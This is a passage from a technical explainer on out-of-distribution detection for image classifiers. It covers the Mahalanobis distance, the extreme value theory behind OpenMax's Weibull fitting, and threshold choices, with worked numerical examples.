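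The constant is the same for every class because it depends only on Σ. To get the probability that x belongs to a class, multiply the class's density by its overall share of the data, then divide by the sum of these products over all classes. This already looks like softmax, except that the exponent contains a squared distance where softmax has a logit. Multiplying out the square gives three terms:

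squared distance = xᵀΣ⁻¹x − 2mᵀΣ⁻¹x + mᵀΣ⁻¹m

The term xᵀΣ⁻¹x does not involve the class centre, so it contributes the same factor to every class and cancels in the division. What remains in the exponent is:

logit = mᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½mᵀΣ⁻¹m + log(share of the class)

This is the weighted sum of features that the last layer of a network computes, plus a constant for each class. The toy network in the first section left out that constant. If each class had its own covariance, the term with x squared would differ between classes, so it would not cancel.

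Detecting unknown inputs depends on the term that cancels. The cat class still has its centre at (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25. An equally common dog class has the same variances and its centre at (6, 0). An input at (2, 0) has a squared distance of 1 from the cat centre and 4 from the dog centre, which gives cat a probability of 81.8%. An input at (2, 5) is ten standard deviations from both centres on the second feature. Its squared distances are 101 and 104, but the probability of cat is still 81.8%, because softmax depends only on the difference of 3. The Mahalanobis detector uses the distance to the nearest centre, which is 1 for the first input and about 10 for the second.

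Gaussian classes with a shared covariance imply a softmax classifier, but the converse is false. For example, a feature might be 1 for 80% of cats and 20% of dogs, and 0 for the rest. If both classes are equally common, the probability of cat is 80% when the feature is 1 and 20% when it is 0. A softmax classifier can reproduce these probabilities exactly, with a logit of about 2.77 × feature − 1.39 for cat and 0 for dog, even though a feature with only two values isn't Gaussian. Softmax probabilities determine only the ratios between the class densities at each point, and densities with many different shapes can have the same ratios.

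Lee and colleagues claimed only that the features "might also follow" a Gaussian distribution. As support, they showed that assigning each test image to the closest centre by Mahalanobis distance is about as accurate as softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This is reasonable evidence that the centres are in the right places, but weaker evidence that the features are Gaussian, because classification depends on differences between distances while a detector depends on the distances themselves.

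Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, consider it implausible that all classes share one covariance. Since each logit is a weighted sum of the features, the direction of a feature vector largely determines its class. Training therefore tends to stretch each class outward in its own direction, which gives the classes different covariances. Their plot of a digit classifier with two features shows this pattern. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested larger networks and found that some fit the Gaussian model fairly well, while others have classes with clearly different spreads and many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce.

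### The full method of 2018 and the version in use today

The detector that set records in 2018 had two more parts, one of which was input perturbation. The method finds the closest class centre, changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction reduces the distance to that centre, and measures the distance again. An earlier detector, ODIN, used the same kind of perturbation to raise the top softmax probability, after dividing the logits by a constant. Both perturbations were meant to widen the gap between the scores of known and unknown inputs.

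The other part of the method combines layers. A deep network computes many intermediate representations before the final feature vector, and the early ones capture simpler properties of the picture. The full method averages the output of each block of layers over the picture to get one number per channel, then computes class centres and a covariance shared across classes for each block. The final score is a weighted sum of the distances from all blocks. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, learns the weights from examples of known and unknown inputs.

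Lee and colleagues added these parts step by step to a ResNet, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-10, with the house numbers of SVHN as unknown inputs:

| Detector | Unknown inputs accepted (FPR95) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 68% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 13% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 45% | 0.939 |
| … with input perturbation | 8% | 0.983 |
| … with several layers | 9% | 0.984 |
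| … with both | 4% | 0.991 |

Mahalanobis distance alone clearly beat softmax but lost to ODIN. Either addition was enough to beat ODIN. The full method beat ODIN on every pair of datasets in the paper's main comparison, sometimes by a wide margin. When a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 was tested on LSUN scene photographs as unknown inputs, ODIN accepted 54% of them and the full Mahalanobis method accepted 9%.

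These figures depend on tuning with unknown images that a deployed detector would not have. Lee and colleagues chose the layer weights and the size of the perturbation using 1,000 known images and 1,000 unknown images, with the unknown ones taken from the same dataset as the test. The detector tested on house numbers had therefore already been tuned on house numbers. They also replaced the unknown images with adversarial examples, which are known images with small changes designed to make the network misclassify them. This barely changed the results in several cases, but for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the share of LSUN scenes accepted as known rose from 9% to 43%, and the share of house numbers rose from 8% to 58%.

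Kamoi and Kobayashi tested what happens when the unknown inputs differ from those used for tuning. When they tuned the full method for the same kind of network on house numbers (SVHN) and tested it on LSUN scenes, its AUROC was 0.434, worse than chance, compared with 0.982 when they tuned it on LSUN. Tuning on TinyImageNet gave 0.984 on LSUN and 0.909 on SVHN. For networks trained on SVHN, the AUROC was 0.98 or higher whichever dataset they used for tuning.

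Researchers have since dropped most of these additions. According to Müller and Hein, the field now uses only the features just before the logits, which leaves no weights to learn and no settings to tune except the threshold. In pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis*, the standard detector likewise takes one set of features, and input perturbation is in a separate optional class.

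The simple version can do well on a good network. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) tested it on vision transformers, a newer network design, trained first on the large ImageNet-21k collection and then on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 images as near unknowns, one such network reached an AUROC of 0.955 using Mahalanobis distance and 0.919 using the top softmax probability. Fort and colleagues reached about 0.96 when they sorted the same kinds of images by eye. On a ResNet trained in the same two stages, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.817 and the top softmax probability 0.812. The 2018 results are therefore a poor guide to what a user can expect from the "Mahalanobis distance" in current software, because the method has changed and its performance depends so much on the network.

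### Which directions carry the signal?

The Mahalanobis distance has a second form that shows where a high score comes from. Every cloud of data has a set of principal directions, at right angles to one another, along which the coordinates are uncorrelated. The first principal direction is the one with the largest variance, the next has the largest variance among the directions at right angles to it, and so on. In mathematical terms, they are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues. In these terms:

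squared distance = sum over all principal directions of (deviation along the direction)² / (variance along the direction)

In the cloud turned by 45 degrees, the principal directions are the two diagonals, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The input (1, −1) deviates only along the narrow diagonal, by 1.41. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 2 / 0.25 = 8, so its distance is 2.83, as before.

Dividing by the variance gives low-variance directions great influence. A deviation of 0.5 adds about 0.06 to the squared distance if the variance is 4, but 25 if the variance is 0.01. Final feature vectors have many low-variance directions because a few directions account for most of the variance.

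Kamoi and Kobayashi used this form to find out which directions are useful for detecting unknown inputs. They tested a 512-feature ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the unknown inputs. The distance computed from only the first nine directions, which hold about 70% of the variance, gave an AUROC of 0.88, slightly below the 0.89 of Euclidean distance. The other 503 directions gave 0.94, the same as all 512.

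Kamoi and Kobayashi then tested how useful the directions are for classification. A simple classifier using the nine widest directions was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512. Using the other 503, it was only 20.5% accurate, against 10% for guessing. They calculated these directions slightly differently, without first subtracting the class centres. Subtracting them would have given every class the same average. When they repeated the detection test without subtracting the centres, the 503 narrow directions again reached an AUROC of 0.94. So in this network, directions that barely help to separate known classes such as cats and trucks are enough to distinguish those classes from house numbers.

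A network with ten classes can separate them with nine directions, because ten class centres fit into nine dimensions. Along the remaining directions, known pictures of every class have nearly the same value. That value does little to identify a picture's class, but a departure from it suggests that the picture is unlike anything in the training set. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that unknown inputs do vary more than known ones along these directions, though their experiments don't explain why. The logits hardly depend on these directions, so softmax barely reflects the difference, while the Mahalanobis distance magnifies it.

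Two further results support their account. First, the detector worked as well without the classes. Kamoi and Kobayashi replaced the class centres with a single centre and covariance for all training data, which they call the marginal Mahalanobis distance, and the AUROC against house numbers stayed at 0.939. (A later variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts this class-free distance from the ordinary one.) Second, combining the detector with ODIN, which works from softmax, usually helped. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tuned on house numbers, the AUROC against LSUN scenes was 0.811 for ODIN, 0.861 for the Mahalanobis method, and 0.984 for the two together. Combining them would have helped little if both relied on the same information.

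More recent work on medical images supports this. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses feature vectors and then reconstructs them, and studied the reconstruction errors. On tissue images, the ratio of the error for unknown inputs to the error for known ones was on average 1.64 times larger in the narrow directions than in the wide ones. Scoring the errors by Mahalanobis distance instead of plain squared length raised the average AUROC over five tests from 0.816 to 0.860.

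However, the finding does not hold for every network. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) measured detection in several modern image networks using only the widest or only the narrowest directions. One vision transformer got its best result mostly from the narrow directions. The number of widest directions needed ranged from a few to nearly all, depending on the network.

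*ReMaD* does the opposite of Kamoi and Kobayashi and keeps only the directions with the largest variance, on the grounds that dividing by a variance close to zero magnifies noise. Either choice can be right, because a low-variance direction may reflect a real regularity in the training data or an accident of the sample. Kamoi and Kobayashi's main experiment also used far unknowns, house numbers, which differ from the known animals and vehicles in many ways. A near unknown may differ from a known class mainly in the features that separate the known classes from each other.

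### Typical inputs are far from their own centre

With thousands of features, almost no members of a class lie close to its centre, although two-dimensional drawings of clusters suggest that most do. After whitening, a Gaussian input's squared distance from the centre is the sum of one squared deviation per dimension, and each of these averages 1. The widely used ResNet-50 produces feature vectors with 2,048 dimensions. In that many dimensions, the squared distance averages 2,048, so the distance is about 45.

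The distances also vary little. *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026) states that when the true centre and covariance are known, the squared distance exactly follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions. With 2,048 dimensions, the squared distance has a standard deviation of 64, and 95% of inputs lie at distances between 43.9 and 46.6. Inputs therefore lie mostly in a thin shell, with almost none near the centre.

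The shell forms because, moving out from the centre of a Gaussian, volume at first grows faster than density falls. Moving from a distance of 22.6 to 45.3 lowers the density by a factor of about 10³³³, while the volume of an equally thin shell grows by a factor of about 10⁶¹⁶. The course notes *Gaussian Annulus Theorem* state that, in general, the shell lies at a distance equal to the square root of the number of dimensions and doesn't get thicker as dimensions are added.

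An input can therefore be atypical even if its Mahalanobis distance is small. In this example, an input at a distance of 20 would have a squared distance more than 25 standard deviations below the average, making it far less typical than one at 47. The detector still ranks it as more "known" because it rejects only large distances.

The random variation of 2,048 directions can also hide a clear difference in one of them. An input shifted by five standard deviations along a single direction would be an obvious outlier in two dimensions, but in 2,048 the shift adds only 25 to a squared distance whose standard deviation is already 64. By contrast, if an unknown class has just 10% more variance than the known ones in every direction, the average squared distance rises by 205, more than three standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance is good at adding up many small irregularities, which fits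 Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that hundreds of low-variance directions are better for detecting house numbers than nine high-variance ones.

By the same arithmetic, a detector can miss a class that a trained classifier would separate easily. Suppose an unknown class has the same covariance as the known ones and its centre is 10 units from the nearest known centre in Mahalanobis distance. A classifier trained on both classes would misclassify about 3 inputs in 10 million. The detector has no examples of the unknown class, so it can't single out the direction that separates the two. The average squared distance of the unknown inputs is 2,148, only 100 above that of the known ones, so a threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs also accepts more than half of the unknown ones.

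Measuring fewer directions would reduce this background variation. If the 10-unit difference lay entirely within 20 directions and the detector used only those, the difference would add 100 to a squared distance that averages 20 and has a standard deviation of about 6. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) proposes a signal of this kind for near unknowns. It measures the Mahalanobis distance only within the directions where the predicted class's activity is concentrated. The signal misses any deviation outside those directions, so it is meant to complement an existing detector, as the paper's title indicates.

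If real features were Gaussian, the chi-squared distribution would also supply the threshold. To accept 95% of known inputs in 2,048 dimensions, a detector would reject squared distances above about 2,154. (pytorch-ood's scores are much smaller because its code halves the squared distance and doesn't divide the covariance by the number of training examples, but the ranking is the same.) Müller and Hein's tests show that real features often depart too far from the Gaussian model for this to work, so practitioners usually set the threshold from observed distances. Di Salvo and colleagues, for example, use the 95th percentile of the scores of known images held out of training.

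## Why fit a Weibull curve to the largest distances, and how is it joined to the Mahalanobis distance?

A threshold set by counting observed distances is reliable only where there are enough of them. If a class has 1,300 training pictures, 65 lie beyond its 95th percentile, only one or two lie beyond its 99.9th, and none lie beyond the largest distance. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with this sparse upper end. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of floods worse than any on record, and OpenMax applies it to distances from a class centre. The theory gives good reasons for fitting some curve to the largest distances, but weaker reasons for choosing the Weibull curve.

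### Two limit theorems

One theorem concerns maxima. Draw n values independently from a distribution, keep the largest, and repeat this many times. As n grows, the largest values, once suitably shifted and rescaled, may settle into a stable distribution. If they do, it belongs to a single family, the generalised extreme value (GEV) distributions:

probability that the maximum is at most z = exp(−(1 + γ(z − μ)/σ)^(−1/γ))

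Here μ sets the location and σ the scale. The number γ, the tail index, separates three types:

- Fréchet (γ above 0): the data have a heavy tail, so values many times larger than usual turn up now and then.
- Gumbel (γ = 0): the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(z − μ)/σ)). Gaussian and exponential data lead to this type.
- Reversed Weibull (γ below 0): the values have a finite upper end. Data spread evenly between two limits lead to this type.

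Two short calculations show where the difference comes from. If n independent values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they all lie below 1 − x/n with probability (1 − x/n)^n, which tends to exp(−x) as n grows. The maximum approaches the upper limit of 1, and the result is a reversed Weibull. An exponential value exceeds log n + x with probability exp(−x)/n, so all n lie below that point with probability (1 − exp(−x)/n)^n, which tends to exp(−exp(−x)), the Gumbel formula. Exponential values have no upper limit, and their maximum keeps growing with log n.

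The other theorem concerns every value above a high threshold. As the threshold rises towards the upper end of the distribution, the amounts by which values exceed it approach a generalised Pareto distribution (GPD):

probability that the excess is at most y = 1 − (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ)

The tail index γ is the same as for the maxima. When γ is 0, the formula becomes 1 − exp(−y/σ), an exponential distribution. When γ is negative, no excess can be larger than σ/|γ|.

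Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, note that a large majority of well-known distributions meet the theorem's condition. To apply the theorem, a statistician uses only the k largest values in the sample. A small k makes the estimates noisy, while a large k includes ordinary values to which the limit formula does not apply.

### The argument for the Weibull curve

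LibMR, the library that OpenMax uses, came out of research on face and fingerprint recognition. In *Meta-Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2010) wanted to predict whether a recognition system's best match is correct. Such a system compares a new photograph with a gallery of enrolled people and gives each person a similarity score. At most one score belongs to the right person, which is too few to model correct matches. The other scores, often hundreds of them, can be used to model wrong matches, and a correct match should be an outlier relative to them. Scheirer and colleagues therefore set the top score aside, fitted a Weibull curve to the next highest scores, and tested whether the top score was too high to belong with them.

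They conceded that being in the tail does not by itself justify extreme value theory, because the top values of any distribution follow that distribution. They justified it by imagining the gallery divided into groups, which they call portfolios. The best score in each group is a maximum over many people, so the limit theorem for maxima applies to it, and the highest scores overall come from these group maxima. Most recognition systems produce scores with a lower and an upper limit, which leaves only the Weibull type. The argument requires no assumption about how the wrong scores are distributed, and it requires only exchangeability, which is a weaker condition than independence.

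In their experiments with one face-recognition algorithm, at the setting where the two kinds of error were equally frequent, the Weibull test mispredicted about 10% of cases, compared with 20% for a plain threshold on the score. The method also worked for fingerprints, object recognition and image retrieval. On the scores of two other face-recognition algorithms, Weibull and reversed Weibull fits both predicted better than a GEV fit, which Scheirer and colleagues took as confirmation that the Weibull type is right. But the GEV family includes the reversed Weibull as a special case, so the result may only mean that the more flexible family was harder to estimate from the 75 scores in each tail.

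### Why the argument does not carry over to OpenMax

Scheirer and colleagues fitted a Weibull curve to the scores from comparing one photograph with many wrong people, whereas OpenMax fits one to the distances of many training pictures from the centre of their own class. Each of these distances comes from a single picture and is not the smallest or largest of a group.

The largest distances in a sample also differ from the maxima of groups. For example, if twelve distances are split into the groups (1, 8, 9), (2, 3, 4), (5, 6, 7) and (10, 11, 12), the group maxima are 9, 4, 7 and 12, but the four largest distances are 9, 10, 11 and 12. The theorem for maxima describes group maxima, while OpenMax fits its curve to the largest distances. Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, raise this objection against the Extreme Value Machine, a related classifier,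 and point out that the k largest values should be modelled with a GPD. The same objection applies to OpenMax.

The argument from limits is also weaker than it looks, because a quantity with an upper limit can still have maxima of the Gumbel type. If feature vectors are Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which has no upper limit and has maxima of the Gumbel type. Real distances do have an upper limit, because pixel values are limited and a network computes a continuous function of them. Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, apply this reasoning to the errors of a neural network and conclude only that γ is negative or zero, where zero is the Gumbel type. A limit far beyond the data also makes no practical difference. For example, no sample of realistic size would reveal that a Gaussian had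 been cut off at 100 standard deviations.

Finally, OpenMax uses the wrong form of the Weibull curve. In theory, the limit for maxima is the reversed Weibull, which has a finite upper end and no lower limit. OpenMax's formula is the ordinary Weibull, the limit for minima, which starts at a finite lower end (the shift) and has no upper limit. Wang and colleagues repeat the limit argument for their radio transmitters but also give the ordinary formula. The missing upper end does little harm in practice, since the score is already close to 1 for very distant inputs.

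If features are Gaussian, γ is 0 and OpenMax's ordinary Weibull can take the correct limiting form. With shape 1, its formula is 1 − exp(−(distance − shift)/scale), which is the exponential distribution given by the theorem for exceedances, with the shift as the threshold. For other values of γ, it can only approximate the GPD. Because the limit theorems do not require the Weibull, it is best seen as a flexible curve that often fits well enough.

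### What LibMR fits

OpenMax calls LibMR's FitHigh function. LibMR's description labels FitHigh "larger is better" and FitLow "smaller is better", which makes sense for similarity scores. For distances, larger is worse, but FitHigh is still the right choice because it fits the high end of the data. The library was built to calculate w-scores, which *Robust Fusion* (Scheirer et al., 2010) introduced to put the outputs of several recognition systems on a common scale. A fitted LibMR object stores the transformations needed to turn a new value into a score.

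Bendale and Boult warn that LibMR's fit differs slightly from that of other packages, such as MATLAB's wblfit function. Programs can differ in how they handle the shift. Curves are usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, warns that this can fail for a Weibull with a free shift. When the shape is below 1, the density is infinite at the shift, so moving the shift up to the smallest observation makes the likelihood infinite. A program has to avoid this, for example by fixing the shift in advance or keeping the shape above 1. Two programs can therefore fit different curves to the same 20 distances, so anyone reproducing a published OpenMax result should use the same fitting routine.

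### The generalised Pareto alternative

The simplest fix is to fit a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to the same distances. The threshold is the 21st-largest distance, and the GPD describes how far the 20 largest exceed it. *Sparse Representation-based Open Set Recognition* (2017) uses the GPD because fitting a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution would require splitting the data into segments and taking the maximum of each. The survey *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks* (2024) reports that Weibull, reversed Weibull and GPD fits are all used for open-set recognition.

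Junike and Oesting report that standard GPD estimators often give a positive γ even when the data must have an upper limit. The fitted curve then has a heavy tail that the true distribution can't have. They propose an estimator that always gives a negative γ.

Vignotto and Engelke changed the distances as well as the curve. Their GPD classifier has no class centres. It measures how far a new input lies from individual training points and examines the k nearest. If the input lies among the known data, a larger training set would contain points ever closer to it, so the smallest possible distance is 0. If the input lies outside, a gap remains however many points one collects. The test statistic is:

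average over the k nearest points of log(distance to that point / distance to the next point after the k nearest)

For a known input described by p features, the statistic tends to −1/p, because the number of training points within a small radius grows as the radius to the power p. For an input separated from the training points by a gap, it tends to 0. Suppose there are two features and k is 4. An input whose five nearest training points lie at distances 0.10, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20 and 0.22 has a statistic of −0.40, not far from the expected −0.5. If all five points are 5 units farther away, the ratios are close to 1 and the statistic is −0.01. The classifier rejects inputs whose statistic is too close to 0 and inputs in regions where training points are very sparse.

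The GEV classifier records the distance from each training point to its nearest neighbour. This distance is the smallest of many and cannot fall below 0, so its negative is a maximum with an upper limit of 0. Extreme value theory therefore does support a reversed Weibull here. The classifier rejects a new input if its nearest neighbour is improbably far away.

On thyroid data with 21 measurements per person, Vignotto and Engelke treated healthy people as known and patients as unknown. The GPD classifier reached an AUROC of 0.931 and the GEV classifier 0.897, compared with 0.912 for a one-class support vector machine, an established method for finding outliers. These results show that classifiers with a sounder basis in extreme value theory can compete, but only on small sets of measurements. They left features from image networks to future work.

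### The combined detector step by step

Joining the Mahalanobis distance to the Weibull curve requires only a change of distance in OpenMax's first algorithm. The preparation takes three steps:

1. Compute the class centres and the shared covariance as the Mahalanobis detector does, but only from training examples that the network classifies correctly.
2. Measure the Mahalanobis distance of each of these examples from its own class centre.
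3. For each class, fit a Weibull curve to the largest of these distances, for example the 20 largest.

For a new input, the detector measures the Mahalanobis distance to each class centre and converts it into a score using that class's Weibull curve. It can then reject the input if the score for the predicted class exceeds a limit, or pass the scores to OpenMax's logit revision.

Suppose an input lies at a distance of 10.5 from the centre of its predicted class, in a network with a few dozen features. If that class is A, whose curve has shift 8, scale 1.2 and shape 1.8, the distance exceeds the shift by 2.5, or 2.08 times the scale. Raising 2.08 to the power 1.8 gives 3.75, and exp(−3.75) is 0.024, so the Weibull score is 0.976. If the predicted class is B, whose curve has a shift of 11, the distance is below the shift and the score is 0. With a limit of 0.95, the detector rejects the input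 if the predicted class is A and accepts it if the predicted class is B.

OpenMax's logit revision leads to the same decisions. With α = 1 and a top logit of 10, it would reduce class A's logit to 0.24 and move the other 9.76 to "unknown", but would leave class B's logit at 10.

The separate Weibull curves give each class its own radius, which the shared covariance cannot do, and this is the main advantage of combining the two methods. The curves correct only for the size of a class's cloud, so a class whose cloud stretches in an unusual direction still gets misleading distances.

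Weibull curves help less in systems that compute a separate covariance for each class. The squared distances of a class's training examples, measured with that class's own covariance, average exactly the number of features, however spread out the class is. The curves can therefore correct only for differences between classes in how far their outliers reach.

An implementer also has to decide which class supplies the score. Suppose another input lies 10.5 from the centre of A and 10.8 from the centre of B. A detector that uses the nearest centre picks A and rejects the input, while one that uses the lowest Weibull score accepts it because B's score is 0. OpenMax uses the logits, so its decision depends on which class has the highest logit. Using the lowest score best fits the idea that classes differ in spread, but a class with a very wide curve then accepts more unknown inputs.

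### What the curve can change

If all classes shared one Weibull curve, the fit could not improve the AUROC. The score would never fall as distance grows, and wherever the curve rises, sorting inputs by score would give the same order as sorting them by distance, and every threshold on the score would correspond to a threshold on the distance. The fit could improve decisions only by suggesting a better threshold.

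Fitting a separate curve to each class can change how inputs rank. For example, an unknown input might be at a distance of 10 from class A's centre, and a genuine member of class B at 10.5 from B's centre. Ranking by distance would wrongly treat the unknown input as the more "known" of the two. The Weibull scores, 0.92 for the unknown input and 0 for the member of B, put them in the right order. But a simple percentile for each class would also adjust for the difference in spread, without any curve.

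The flat parts of the curve can make the ranking worse. All inputs below the shift, including most known inputs, get a score of 0. If the distances of known inputs follow a bell curve and those of unknown inputs follow the same curve moved up by 1.9 standard deviations, ranking by distance gives an AUROC of 0.91. When the shift lies at the point that 1.5% of known inputs exceed, which is where a tail of 20 begins in a class of 1,300, about 60% of unknown inputs fall below it and tie with nearly all the known ones. With each tie counted as half, the AUROC drops to 0.69. The detector also cannot be set to accept exactly 95% of known inputs, because at least 98.5% of them share the lowest score.

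At large distances, the scores are all close to or exactly 1. For a class with 1,300 training pictures and 2,048 Gaussian features, the distances average about 45.2, and the 20 largest begin at about 46.8. The excesses over 46.8 average only 0.25, so the curve climbs from 0 to nearly 1 within a single unit of distance. An input at 50 gets a score of 0.999997. Beyond about 56, double-precision arithmetic rounds the score to exactly 1, so all such inputs tie. If some known inputs also lie that far out, the score cannot rank them ahead of unknown ones. Ranking inputs by ((distance − shift)/scale)^shape, the quantity inside the exponential, avoids this because it keeps growing with distance.

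A method needs more than a single distance to improve the ranking within a class. *MahaVar* (2026) uses the variance of an input's distances to all the class centres, because the smallest distance alone does not show how sharply the nearest class stands out.

### When extrapolation matters

A fitted curve can also place a threshold beyond the largest training distance, but few users need one there. Junike and Oesting note that a new value exceeds the largest of N earlier ones with probability 1/(N + 1) if all N + 1 values are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. With 1,300 training pictures, a threshold at the largest distance would therefore reject only about 0.08% of known inputs. A user who can tolerate rejecting 1% or 5% of them does not need to extrapolate.

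Some applications need a stricter threshold than counting past cases can justify. In *Extreme Binary Classification*, Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) consider tasks such as cancer screening, where a classifier should miss fewer than one case in N after training on only N cases. They use extreme value theory to add a margin beyond the largest observed value. Because one observed maximum cannot determine the curve, they suggest using about √N of the largest values, which would be 36 for a class of 1,300. Their guarantee assumes that the GPD approximation becomes accurate quickly, and they call their analysis an "optimistic scenario".

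Junike and Oesting's experiment shows how soon extrapolation can fail. They used the largest 270 of 100,000 errors to estimate the errors of a network that prices financial contracts. The estimates were accurate for levels exceeded by between 0.25% and 0.01% of errors. They were unreliable for higher levels, even though each test set still contained about ten errors above the last reliable level. OpenMax uses much less data, with a default of 20 distances per class.

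### Why a Weibull score is not the probability of "unknown"

*Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty* (2019) calls the value of the fitted Weibull curve a "statistical outlier probability". The value describes where a distance falls among the most distant training examples of one class. Despite the name, a score of 0.98 does not mean a 98% chance that the input is unknown.

In Bendale and Boult's example class of 1,224 correctly classified pictures, the curve describes the 20 farthest from the centre, or 1.6% of the class. At a score of 0.5, half of those 20 would be expected to lie farther out, so about 0.8% of the class lies at least that far from the centre. At the worked example's score of 0.976, the share is about 0.04%. These percentages measure how unusual the distance would be for a member of the class.

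The probability that an input is unknown also depends on how common unknown inputs are and how far out they tend to lie. Suppose a detector receives 10,000 inputs and rejects those with a score above 0.5, which include about 0.8% of the known inputs and half of the unknown ones. If 100 inputs are unknown, it rejects 50 of them along with about 81 known inputs, so only 38% of the rejected inputs are unknown. If 5,000 are unknown, it rejects 2,500 of them and about 41 known inputs, so 98% of the rejected inputs are unknown, even though the curve and the limit haven't changed. A curve fitted only to known classes can't supply this probability, because the training data contains no information about how common unknown inputs will be.

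Scheirer and colleagues did not treat their scores as literal error rates either. They often got good results by requiring a score above 1 − 10⁻⁸. Read literally, that threshold would allow one false alarm in 100 million, but the error rates in their experiments were several per cent or more. OpenMax's final probability of "unknown" is even further from a literal probability, because OpenMax mixes Weibull scores with logits and then applies softmax.

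### Simpler cut-offs

Recent applied systems that use the Mahalanobis distance often don't fit a Weibull curve. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) describes a system that identifies drones by their radio signals. The system gives each class its own covariance and sets each class's threshold at the mean training distance plus three standard deviations. If the distances are Gaussian, this rule accepts 99.87% of known inputs, because it rejects only large distances. The paper calls the threshold a 99.7% boundary, which would be correct if the rule also rejected distances more than three standard deviations below the mean.

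*A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition* (2025) describes an electronic gas sensor that also uses a covariance for each class. It rejects an input if the distance to the nearest centre exceeds the 95th percentile of the distances in a validation set. The survey *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (2023) covers two other thresholds, a quantile of the chi-squared distribution and the largest distance seen in each class.

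For the class with 1,300 pictures and 2,048 Gaussian features, the rules would give these thresholds if all estimates were exact:

| Rule | Reject beyond a distance of | Known inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution | 46.4 | 5% |
| 95th percentile of validation distances | 46.4 | 5% |
| Weibull score above 0.5 | 47.0 | 0.8% |
| Mean plus three standard deviations | 47.4 | 0.13% |
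| Weibull score above 0.95 | 47.5 | 0.06% |

The rules differ here only in how many known inputs they reject. Raising the percentile from 95 to 99.2 would give the same cutoff as the Weibull threshold of 0.5.

These thresholds give different results when features are not Gaussian. The chi-squared quantile depends entirely on the Gaussian model. The three-sigma rule uses the observed mean and spread, but its error rate still assumes a bell curve. If the distances followed an exponential distribution, the rule would reject 1.8% of known inputs, 14 times as many as intended. A percentile requires no assumption about the distribution's shape, only enough validation examples that resemble future known inputs, so it is the safest default for error rates of 1% or more.

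### How much evidence supports the combination?

There is very little direct evidence for fitting Weibull curves to Mahalanobis distances. The drone and gas systems use the Mahalanobis distance with simpler thresholds, while Bendale and Boult, and Wang and colleagues, fit Weibull curves to a mix of Euclidean and cosine distance. None of them compares a detector that combines Mahalanobis distance and Weibull curves with OpenMax on the same network and data, and such comparisons are rare, if they exist at all. The case for combining the two methods therefore depends on results for each one separately.

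In the closest test of the Weibull step, *Open-Set Recognition with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (2020) reports that two much simpler decision rules can significantly outperform the Weibull-based rule of CROSR, a leading open-set method at the time. The paper attributes this to the Weibull fit being too sensitive to training examples far from their class centre.

This effect can be strong. For example, if 20 tail distances exceed the shift by 0.25 on average and the shape is fixed at 1, the best-fitting scale is the average excess, 0.25, and an input 1 unit beyond the shift gets a score of 0.98. If a stray 10 units beyond the shift replaces one of the 20 examples, the scale rises to 0.74 and the same input's score falls to 0.74, so a limit of 0.95 no longer rejects it. The 95th percentile of the class would not move, because the stray replaces an example that was already beyond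 it.

Anyone considering the combined detector should therefore compare it with a separate percentile cutoff for each class, computed from the same Mahalanobis distances. These cutoffs also adjust for differences in spread between classes, so any advantage the combined detector still has would have to come from the Weibull curve.

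## Why are valid inputs rejected?

A percentile cut-off or Weibull curve computed from training distances works only if new members of a class lie about as far from its centre as the training examples do. They usually lie farther out, so the detector rejects valid inputs. In one of Bendale and Boult's examples, softmax correctly classified a photograph of a gyromitra, a kind of mushroom, with a probability of 0.9991, but OpenMax rejected it as unknown.

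Training distances are too short because the covariance matrix is estimated from the same examples, and because the network fits its training images more tightly than new ones.

### How an example shortens its own distance

A training example that lies far out in some direction raises the estimated variance in that direction. The Mahalanobis distance divides by this variance, so the example lowers its own distance. A new input isn't used to estimate the covariance matrix, so its distance isn't lowered in this way.

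A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Take n training examples with d features each, place the known class centre at zero, and let S be the estimated covariance, which is the average of xxᵀ over the examples. The training examples then have an average squared distance of:

average of xᵀS⁻¹x = trace(S⁻¹ × average of xxᵀ) = trace(S⁻¹S) = d

If S has an inverse, S⁻¹S is the identity matrix, and its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) is d. The training average is therefore d, however poor the estimate is.

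For new inputs, the average of xxᵀ is the true covariance Σ, which does not cancel against S⁻¹. If the data are Gaussian, S⁻¹ averages Σ⁻¹ × n/(n − d − 1), so:

average squared distance of new inputs = d × n/(n − d − 1)

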